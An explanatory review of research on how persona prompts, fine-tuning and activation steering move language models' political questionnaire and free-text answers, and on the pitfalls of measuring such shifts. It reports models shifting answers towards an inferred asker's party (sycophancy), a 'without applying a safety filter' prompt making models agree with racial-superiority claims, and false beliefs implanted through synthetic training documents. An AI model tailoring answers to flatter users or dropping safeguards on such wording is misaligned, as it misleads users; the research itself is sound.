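# How precisely system prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering shift a language model's political attitudes

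## Three ways to change a model's political answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok let people chat with such a model. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how the survey question is worded, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on the CITP Blog, which is run by a research centre at Princeton University.

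There are three main ways to change a model's political answer to a question. An operator, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, can put instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Someone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Someone with access to the numbers the model computes as it writes can change them directly, which researchers call activation steering.

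### From question to answer

The model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the model answers a question like "Should the minimum wage be raised?", much of the reply depends on the first few tokens drawn. A reply that opens with "Yes" will usually go on to give reasons for yes, because the scores for each new token depend on all the text before it, including the reply so far.

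The scores come from a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer in turn adds to it twice. First, the layer's attention component adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "raised" can include information from "minimum wage". Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately and often adds facts from training. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into scores for the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

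A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what each layer does to the vectors passing through it. The model uses the same weights for every question. Activations, including the residual stream, are the values it computes for a particular text, so they differ from one question to the next.

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany (Timoneda 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and usually also on human or automated rankings of competing answers. This produces an instruct model, the kind used in familiar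 chatbots, which answers "Paris".

### Changing the input

A system prompt reaches the model as ordinary tokens ahead of the user's. Suppose an operator writes, "You believe that employers and workers should settle wages without the state," and the user then asks about the minimum wage. Attention lets every later position draw on the operator's sentence, which changes the residual stream at the start of the reply and raises the scores of tokens that begin an answer opposing it, while the weights stay the same. Instruction training has taught the model to act on such a sentence, whereas a base model might write more sentences of the same kind.

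Many experiments use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as someone with stated views. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) replaced the default system prompt with persona prompts of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person. They point out that a platform can also derive such a prompt automatically from a user's history.

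Writing a system prompt takes the least effort of the three methods and is the one most people can use. A developer who rents a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model, can write the whole system prompt. A user of a finished chat product normally can't edit the operator's prompt but can type much the same instruction into the conversation. The instruction takes a few minutes to write and adds about a hundred tokens of processing to each request, and deleting the text removes it.

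Users can also shift a model's answers through the input alone, without meaning to give it instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, began each question with a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. They used 500 survey items on which American partisans disagree strongly. Without the sentence, the answers of six leading models were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the items. With it, this fell to 14–43%. Information that the user doesn't restate seems to have far less effect. In the CITP Blog audit, 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, first with memory of past conversations on and then with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own side by 0.10 standard deviations. The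 two results aren't directly comparable, since the first comes from fixed answer options and the second from free text in a consumer app.

A chat product also has parts outside the model. Timoneda mentions classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, and filters that alter an answer before the user sees it. When a chatbot's political answers change overnight, an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer edited the system prompt, retrained the model, or adjusted a classifier or filter.

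### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning continues the kind of training that turned the base model into an instruct model, but on a smaller and more selective dataset. To change the model's answer on the minimum wage, a developer could collect a few thousand questions about economic policy, each with a reply that argues against state intervention. For each pair, training adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens of the reply score higher. After enough rounds, the model may answer "no" with an empty system prompt, even if the dataset never mentioned the minimum wage.

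The amount of data fine-tuning needs depends on the aim, but it can be small compared with pretraining. Models have learned to follow general instructions from about 13,000 paired examples, and in one case from 1,000, according to the studies that Timoneda cites. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum with what he calls modest amounts of politically aligned text.

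Fine-tuning requires control of the model's weights. Developers have that control over their own models, and so does anyone with suitable hardware who downloads an open-weight model. For a small model, a single graphics processor can be enough. Some developers have also sold fine-tuning of closed models as a service, where the customer supplies the examples but never receives the weights. Fine-tuning takes more work and money at the start than prompting, because someone has to assemble the dataset, pay for the computing and test the result. Afterwards, the changed behaviour needs no extra text in each request, so there is no instruction for a user to find.

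### Changing the activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations while leaving the prompt and weights as they are. It relies on the observation, reviewed by Barez and colleagues, that models sometimes represent a concept as a direction in activation space. If left-wing texts shift the residual stream one way and right-wing texts shift it another, the difference between the two is a vector. Bućan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kim, Evans and Schein that found political ideology represented this way.

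In the simplest version of activation steering, a researcher runs the model on contrasting passages, such as arguments for and against wage regulation, and records the activations at some layer. Subtracting the average of one set from the average of the other gives a steering vector. The researcher then asks about the minimum wage and adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at that layer while the model computes its reply. All later layers work from the altered activations, which shifts the final token scores toward one side. Subtracting the vector should shift them the other way. Once the researcher stops adding the vector, the model gives its usual answer to a new question.

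A steering vector can work without being the model's whole representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction that pushes models towards or away from refusing a request, but that other structures affecting refusal may remain unidentified. The same caution applies to any direction labelled "left to right".

Activation steering requires access to the model's internal computation, so only developers and people who run open-weight models on their own machines can use it. An ordinary commercial API only accepts and returns text, so its users can't add a vector. Adding the vector takes very little computation. Most of the effort goes into running the model and testing which vector to use, at which layer and how strongly.

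Studies in this area often use a linear probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict a property of a text from the language model's activations, such as whether the writer is a Democrat or a Republican. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but researchers need an intervention such as steering to determine whether the model uses it when it writes.

The other tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), addresses the separate problem that a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of only a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature represents a concept a person can name, such as taxation or trade unions, and researchers can then turn that feature up or down.

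### Where the answers fall by default

Measuring whether any of these methods has moved an answer requires a scale and a starting point. The most common scale has two axes, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social matters. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz that researchers have given to many models, places respondents on these axes using 62 propositions, each with four possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). Support for a higher minimum wage counts as economically left, and agreement that people should question all authority counts as libertarian. Other questionnaires have more axes, such as the one Bućan and colleagues used, which has separate axes for the economy, diplomacy, government and society. American studies often measure instead whether an answer is closer to those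 of Democrats or of Republicans.

By default, chat models tend to score left of centre and libertarian on political tests. Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models in the winter of 2023–24. On the Political Compass, where each axis runs from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on the social axis. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also lean left. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored left of centre on three separate instruments. Among open-weight models, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian default mainly in the larger instruct models. It interprets scores near the centre mostly as the absence of a clear political signal.

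The size of a model's measured political lean varies with the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Every model scored to the left of the average member of parliament. But when leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, they agreed most with centre and centre-right parties, which is one reason to doubt that a questionnaire score measures a general attitude. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with real ones and reports left-leaning or centrist tendencies.

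Models from different developers lean to different degrees in their free-text answers. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models for The Washington Post on more than two dozen policy questions and noted which side's arguments each answer contained. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%. Answers were limited to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the result. Ordinary readers have seen a similar lean in longer answers. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025),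 Democrats and Republicans among 10,007 American raters agreed that nearly all of 24 models favoured Democratic views. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived.

Grok, from Elon Musk's company, is the main exception, and a recent one. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), it was the only one of eight models without a significant left lean. Its average was slightly to the right, but within the range of chance. Timoneda found Grok 4.3 markedly more conservative than Grok 3. In a study of nearly 500 races before the 2026 midterms, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, models were told through their APIs to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined the same question, so API answers are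 a poor guide to what most users see.

The source of the usual lean is less certain. Barmettler thinks the likely cause is training on human preferences, and cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models started near the centre and instruction tuning moved them leftward. If so, the default lean also comes from changes to the weights. But base models are hard to question. The five that Rozado tested also came out near the centre, but 42% of their responses were unusable, against 11% for the chat models, and he called the base-model results inconclusive.

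## What counts as a shift in political attitude

Researchers use words like "attitude" and "ideology" for a model's questionnaire answers, the essays it writes and the marks it gives students, but these don't always change together. For example, a new system prompt might switch a model's answer from "disagree" to "agree" when a questionnaire asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The model may still write the same essays about wages and give the same marks to students who write about them.

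### Four meanings of "attitude"

Most studies measure answers to forced-choice items, questions the model must answer from a fixed list. Others measure the slant of free text, meaning the side a reply favours, the arguments it includes and its tone towards each party. A few look for political differences in tasks that don't call for an opinion, such as summarising the news or grading an essay. A study can also look for an internal representation of left and right in the model's activations.

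Forced-choice answers and free text can contradict each other. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in early 2024 on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, using both multiple-choice questions and requests for free text, such as a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to disagree in free text. Free text can also favor one side without stating an opinion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) looks for this covert bias in rhetoric and style.

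A model's political lean on a task can differ from its lean on a questionnaire. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. An even-handed model would produce about a third of its summaries in each category. For Llama 3 models, 50–56% of summaries leaned right, although chat models usually score on the left in questionnaires. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared summaries with their source articles and found the summaries less slanted. Both results can hold because the first study compares the output with an even split and the second compares it with the source.

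Persona prompts that shift a model's questionnaire scores may have less effect on how it performs a task. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models political personas, which moved the larger models' scores on a political compass questionnaire by several points. When the same models judged whether posts were hate speech, the political role, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each accounted for a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14 in the average probability of "hate", on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects are in different units and can't be compared exactly, but the personas didn't dominate the hate speech judgments as they did the questionnaire scores.

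A linear probe can score a model's activations as partisan even when its text favors no side, partly because the score can reflect writing style as well as politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to score Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it completed 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The model's activations fell on the Republican side on average, but its text presented several perspectives. About two thirds of the average score was a constant that reflected where congressional tweets fall on the scale. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, numbered writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

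### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two copies of a model give identical, economically right-wing answers to every item of a questionnaire. One has its original weights and a persona prompt describing a free-market conservative. The other has fine-tuned weights and an empty system prompt. Anyone who can delete the persona prompt can tell the copies apart. This is harder for a tester who sees only the replies, and repeating the questionnaire won't help.

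The closest experiment concerns facts instead of politics. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false beliefs, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They used either the most persuasive of 20 system prompts or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web text. Both versions of the model used the false belief in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, by asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the belief, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge,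 such as a false law of gravity. Linear probes also showed that the model represented prompted beliefs differently from true statements.

The same tests should help with the two conservative copies, though the results would be harder to interpret. A model that abandons the false baking temperature can return to a well-documented true one. The minimum wage question has no such answer, so a model that changes its position in a political argument may simply be agreeing with the person arguing. Törnberg and Schimmel showed how strongly a claimed party identity shifts answers even without an argument. A tester would therefore have to challenge both copies from the left and from the right, and see whether one drifts back towards the original model's position whichever side the challenge comes from. If the weights are available, the tester can also compare both copies' activations with those of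 the original.

Ordinary tasks might also distinguish the copies, but the evidence conflicts. Slocum and colleagues found that a prompted belief carried over into tasks. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such effect for personality. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness they reported on a questionnaire, but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion on a moral dilemma. One likely reason for the difference is that the false facts in Slocum's study came with detailed background and bore directly on the tasks, while "agreeable" is a broad label. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that the personality framework is at fault, because it has limited power to predict behaviour. However, matching the tasks more closely to the questionnaire doesn't seem to be enough. *Evaluating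 Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios around the questionnaire statements, and the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their behaviour poorly.

### What a Political Compass score contains

The Political Compass Test computes its economic and social scores with an unpublished formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered the formula by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the test's website and fitting a linear model to the results. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for a social answer. Random answer sheets score zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social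 axis. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) points out that nobody has validated the test scientifically and recommends reading its scores only as relative measures.

The order of the options also affects the result. A model that always picked the first option would land 4.4 points towards authoritarian on the social axis, regardless of the propositions. To cancel such biases, *Navigating the digital spectrum* asked every question with the options and their labels in four different arrangements and averaged the results. It then calculated the share of answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. This was 50% on both axes for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which is what random answers would give, and about 70% for Gemma 3 27B.

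A score can also move towards the centre when a model keeps its side but expresses it more mildly. When Gemma 3 27B was told to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economics fell from 61% to 21%, while its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

Small changes in wording have moved scores a lot, at least in older models. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each proposition, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they asked for its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Some differences between wordings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Still, both models they tested stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, so the direction of their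 scores was more stable than the size. Among the newer models in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language of the test often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A one-point shift measured with a single wording is therefore weak evidence of a change in attitude.

Questions about real decisions produce artefacts of their own. In Barmettler's test with Swiss referenda, two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, at similar rates whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. These votes show resistance to change, which a left–right score would misrepresent.

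### Reading free text

Free-text replies aren't limited to a fixed list of options, but a person or program has to score them. The easiest way is to search for words. Röttger and colleagues used a program that accepted a reply if it named exactly one option and rejected it if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry". This works for sorting multiple-choice replies but works badly for judging meaning. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a list of hedging words matched 28.6% of the models' explanations, but the count couldn't separate real uncertainty from ordinary careful phrasing.

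Many researchers now use an LLM to judge the text. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each open-ended reply agreed with the proposition, disagreed or did neither. Its labels matched those of two human annotators on 99–100% of 200 replies. This is limited evidence that GPT-4 can label balanced answers, because the prompts had told the models to take a clear stance, 79% of the replies disagreed, and only ten fell into the "neither" group. Kim, Evans and Schein also checked GPT-4o's ratings against human ones in their steering work. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that automated judges agreed on the broad stance of a reply but not on how direct it was or how faithful to its persona.

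A judge's errors can change which model looks most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score with fixed options, at 16.4%, and the lowest with open answers, at 1.4%. The judge sometimes wrongly labeled replies "unknown", which may explain part of the drop. A judge of political attitudes would make the same mistake if it labeled vague replies as neutral.

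### Does forced choice create the lean?

Tam argues that the well-known left lean of chat models may be an artefact of the questionnaire format. A model asked whether the government should regulate corporations more can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides, because the questionnaire doesn't offer that answer. It has to pick an option, which may happen to be the one the test counts as left-wing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) adds that a model that would refuse to give a real user an opinion still has to choose an option, which the researcher records as its preference.

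There is good evidence that models often don't pick an option when they aren't required to. Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four options without insisting on one. Every model gave many replies that the test couldn't score, and four models gave only such replies. Of 100 unscorable replies that the researchers read, 63 set out arguments for both sides and only six were outright refusals. The format may also affect the answer by suggesting who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, often citing the multiple-choice format. When asked which option this person wanted to hear, the models said 75% of the time that it was the one Democrats prefer. A model's account of its own answers is weak evidence about their cause, but adding a sentence that introduced the asker as an academic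 auditor barely changed the answers, which would fit with the models already assuming such an asker.

Forced choice doesn't explain the whole lean, because the lean also appears in free text. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had people rate models' default answers, and average approval of GPT's answers was 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. On some issues, including school vouchers, conservatives approved of most models' answers more than liberals did. Tam's balanced texts come from one small model released in 2024. Forced choice probably exaggerates the lean in models that would otherwise present both sides, and creates it in a few.

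Adding a middle option wouldn't solve the problem. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reviews research on human surveys, where people choose the middle option because they are neutral, are unsure or don't understand the question. A middle option makes surveys more accurate on topics where many people really are neutral, and less accurate on divisive ones. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), by Faulborn and colleagues, instead uses questions from the World Values Survey, varies the prompts and has a program detect the stance of open replies.

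A model's absolute political position matters less when measuring a shift, which requires only a baseline. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on similar grounds because its fixed format allows consistent comparisons, as long as readers treat the result as a position on this test and not as open political reasoning. If the format moves the model's score two points to the left both before and after an intervention, subtracting one score from the other removes that effect.

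That only works if the intervention doesn't change how the model responds to the format. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, one version of the prompt told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, it moved all 12 model variants towards authoritarian, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Some of the largest changes were increases in agreement with a claim of racial superiority and with the advantages of a one-party state, but also with a statement about astrology. The models had apparently become more willing to accept whatever statement they were given, and the test scored this as a political shift.

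### Fine-tuning on film reviews and mathematics

Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of false signal. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets. The datasets came in pairs, one political and one not, for each of four tasks:

| Task | Non-political data | Political data |
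|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters discussing politics with models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

The researchers gave the test to every original and fine-tuned model, using ten wordings and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. This produced 2,693 complete results. The wording and the fine-tuning both affected the results, but the generation settings made little difference. Non-political training significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and the economic score in 11. Political training significantly changed the social score in 13 and the economic score in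 11. Results were broadly the same on 8 Values, a questionnaire with four axes.

Training can shift a model's political score even when the data isn't political, but the size of the shift varies a great deal with the data. In experiments by Kamal and colleagues, training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, while political news moved it by 2.4. Mathematics moved Llama 3 by 3.2 points and political questions by 0.4. The order was reversed for Gemma, whose economic score barely changed with film reviews but moved by 1.5 with labelled news articles. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data makes no difference, which is a broader claim than these results support. The political datasets also weren't assembled to push in a single direction, so the results are little guide to the effect of training on one-sided text.

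The study doesn't establish why fine-tuning on mathematics would shift a political score. The fine-tuning may have changed how the models respond to the test format. Some fine-tuned models failed to answer some of the propositions, so 187 of the 2,880 planned results are missing. The ten prompts varied the wording of the question, but this wouldn't cancel out a new habit such as picking the first option.

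To measure how much political content shifts a fine-tuned model's attitudes, researchers need to compare the model with both its original and a copy trained on the same amount of non-political text in the same format. If training on right-wing economics moves the model three points to the right and the non-political text moves the copy two points in the same direction, the political content accounts for only about one point of the shift. Prompts and steering need similar controls, such as a non-political persona of the same length for a prompt or a random vector of the same size for steering.

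### Precision as four questions

Once a study has shown a real shift, how precisely the method controls it depends on four things: whether a stronger intervention produces a proportionately larger shift, whether the method can reach both ends of an axis, whether it leaves other axes unchanged, and whether it leaves other issues unchanged. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

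An operator can strengthen an intervention by using a more extreme persona, more training examples or a larger multiple of a steering vector. If doubling the strength about doubles the shift, the operator can aim for a position between the extremes. Single forced-choice answers can't show whether the shift is proportional, because they jump from one option to the next. *Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids this problem by computing an expected score from the probabilities the model assigns to the four options. The scale still has ends, so a model that starts near one end has less room to move toward it. Among the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, those that started furthest left moved least when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat and most when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

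The starting point also affects how far a model must move to reach each end of the scale. A model that starts at −4 on a scale from −10 to 10 is 6 points from the left end and 14 from the right end. A shift of 6 points in either direction would take it all the way to the left end but leave it 8 points short of the right end, so a study should report where the model ended up as well as how far it moved. Bućan and colleagues use separate formulas for displacement and for proximity to the target.

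To see whether only the chosen axis moved, a researcher has to measure the others too. The Political Compass makes this easier because each proposition counts towards only one of its two scores. If training on economics also moves the social score, the model must have changed its answers to the social propositions as well. Models can also follow an instruction on one axis but not the other. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* asked models to be both authoritarian and left-wing, an average of 74% of economic answers were left-wing, excluding the smallest model, but only 48% of social answers were authoritarian, which is about chance.

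An axis score can't show whether only the chosen issue moved. A model could move one point to the right on economics by completely reversing its answer on one issue or by slightly changing its answers to all 18 propositions. If a developer wanted to change only the model's position on the minimum wage, small changes on all 18 would be a failure, even though the score would be the same as for a reversal on that one issue. To tell which happened, the developer needs the model's answers to each question before and after the intervention, including questions on taxes, trade unions and other issues that the training data didn't cover.

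## System prompts: how far persona instructions reach

Persona prompts are the easiest of the three methods to test on commercial models, because they need only text. In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues tried them on seven models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The strongest personas moved answers most of the way to either end of the economic axis. Personas that combined views in unusual ways, such as left-wing economics with traditional values, were much less effective.

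### Twelve personas and seven models

Each persona leaned in one of four directions (economic left, economic right, authoritarian or libertarian) at one of three intensities. The mildest personas used hedged language, while the strongest left-wing one treated all wealth as theft and collective ownership as the only moral basis for production. Every model answered 70 items ten times under each of the 12 personas and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 answers. For each answer, the model had to choose one of five options, with "neutral" in the middle.

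The questionnaire scores each axis from 0 to 100. On economics, 100 is the left end and 0 the right. On society, 100 is progressive and 0 is traditional. Bućan and colleagues placed each model on a plane with these two axes and calculated its mean displacement from the baseline:

$$D_m = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12}\left\lVert \bar{\mu}_{m,c}-\bar{\mu}_{m,0}\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_{m,c}$ is the average position of model *m* under persona *c*, $\bar{\mu}_{m,0}$ is its average position without a persona, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them. A persona that moves a model 30 points on economics and 40 points on society displaces it by 50 points.

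Mean displacement ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi and Qwen. The uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the ranking is only rough. The ranking also depends on how often a model takes sides by default. Without a persona, Qwen chose "neutral" 82% of the time and Gemini 6%. Some of Qwen's large displacement may therefore come from the persona getting it to give an opinion at all.

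Prompt length had little effect on the result, at least for DeepSeek. A 228-word persona with no political content moved it by 3.9 points, while the four strongest political personas moved it by an average of 37.8.

Bućan and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance, or spread, in the scores came from the prompt and how much from the model. The prompt explained about 88% of the variance on economics and 93% on society, while the choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between prompt and model explained another 8% and 5%, meaning the same persona moved some models further than others.

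The prompt's share depends partly on the choice of personas. Bućan and colleagues wrote theirs to span the political range, and personas that are further apart produce more spread between prompts. Twelve mildly centrist personas would have given the prompt a smaller share with the same seven models. The researchers argue that the small share for model identity wasn't built into the design, because a model that resisted the personas would have stayed near its baseline and stood out from the rest. That is a reasonable check for resistance, but a wide range of personas still shrinks the model's share, because both shares are fractions of the same total.

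Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues that instead kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance. A strong political persona outweighs the differences between leading models, but those differences still matter when nobody sets a persona.

### Distance moved and distance left

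The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models further, but the strongest left-wing one brought them closer to its target. The right-wing persona displaced the models by 52.0 points on average, and the left-wing one by 37.8. Bućan and colleagues also measured proximity, the distance remaining between the models' final position and the target. The models ended 7.9 points from the left end of the economic axis with the left-wing persona, and 11.5 points from the right end with the right-wing one.

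Both results follow from where the models start. Six of the seven start on the left of the economic axis, and the seventh, Grok 4.3, starts only slightly to the right of the middle, at 45.8. Most of them are therefore further from a right-wing persona's target than from a left-wing one's, so a right-wing persona can move them more and still leave them further from its target. The displacements also include movement on the society axis.

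*Navigating the digital spectrum* contains a similar case, with scores averaged over hundreds of prompt variants. On the Political Compass, where the economic axis runs from −10 to 10, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.7 by default. A free-market persona moved the score 9.7 points to 6.9, and a Marxist persona moved it 4.7 points to −7.4. The Marxist persona shifted the score about half as far but left it slightly closer to the end of the scale.

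The starting point doesn't explain every asymmetry, though. On the government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, the seven models in the study by Bućan and colleagues started at about 56, close to the middle. The strongest authoritarian persona moved them down to about 6, nine tenths of the available distance, while the strongest libertarian persona moved them up to about 85, two thirds of the available distance. Both personas moved the models in the requested direction, as Bućan and colleagues stress, but the authoritarian persona worked better than the starting point alone would predict. Authoritarian views may be easier for the models to imitate, or the authoritarian persona may just be worded more extremely, since the study used only one text for each direction and intensity.

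### Earlier studies in the same light

Several earlier studies concluded that persona prompts push models to the right more easily than to the left. In Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, four small open models took the Political Compass Test in the roles of 200,000 invented people, whose short descriptions a language model had written. Most of these roles landed in the left-libertarian quadrant, on average 1.2 to 1.8 points from the model's central position. The researchers then added the words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description. The table gives the resulting shifts, with positive numbers for movement to the right or towards authoritarian:

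| Model | "Right authoritarian": economic | "Right authoritarian": social | "Left libertarian": economic | "Left libertarian": social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +3.20 | +0.16 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 | +2.44 | −0.15 | +0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +2.26 | −2.18 | −1.57 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.13 | −1.99 | −1.27 |

Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that all four models shift strongly towards right-authoritarian positions and less towards left-libertarian ones, but their results support this for only two of the models, Llama and Qwen. Both became slightly more authoritarian even when the label was "left libertarian". Zephyr moved further under the left-libertarian label on both axes, and Mistral did so on economics. The study also reports only displacement, which favours the direction in which a model has more room to move. A 2025 follow-up, *Political Ideology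 Shifts in Large Language Models*, again found a stronger response to right-authoritarian labels across seven models, and the larger models took a wider range of positions. Bućan and colleagues couldn't check the effect of size because the developers of most of their models don't disclose it.

The shifts in the table are modest for a 20-point scale. A two-word label gives a model little information, but a longer description might not have shifted models this small any further. *Navigating the digital spectrum* compared short labels with descriptions of several sentences. The longer descriptions moved the larger models further towards the ends of the economic axis but made no difference to models below 8 billion parameters.

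Real political parties are a different kind of target. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) uses 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German website that compares users' views with the parties' official positions. The statements come from one federal and ten state elections from 2021 to 2023. A model could agree, disagree or stay neutral on each statement. Its score for a party was the percentage of agreement with that party's positions, with half credit when either the model or the party was neutral and the other was not.

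In May 2024, the researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 the personas of the parties' leaders in parliament. With the persona of Alice Weidel of the right-wing AfD, the model's agreement with the AfD rose from 43% to 56%, but it agreed more with the conservative CDU-CSU and the economically liberal FDP, at 64% each. The persona of Friedrich Merz of the CDU-CSU raised agreement with his party from 55% to 68%, and that of Katharina Dröge of the Greens raised agreement with hers from 64% to 70%. The Green persona produced the smallest increase of the three but the closest match, because the model's default answers already agreed with the Greens more than with any other party.

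The AfD result may reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than resistance to far-right views. The prompt contained only the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education, so the model had to supply the party's positions from memory, including those on state-level issues. If it didn't know them, it may have fallen back on generally conservative answers. Bućan and colleagues raise the same concern about party-based tests, especially for centrist parties.

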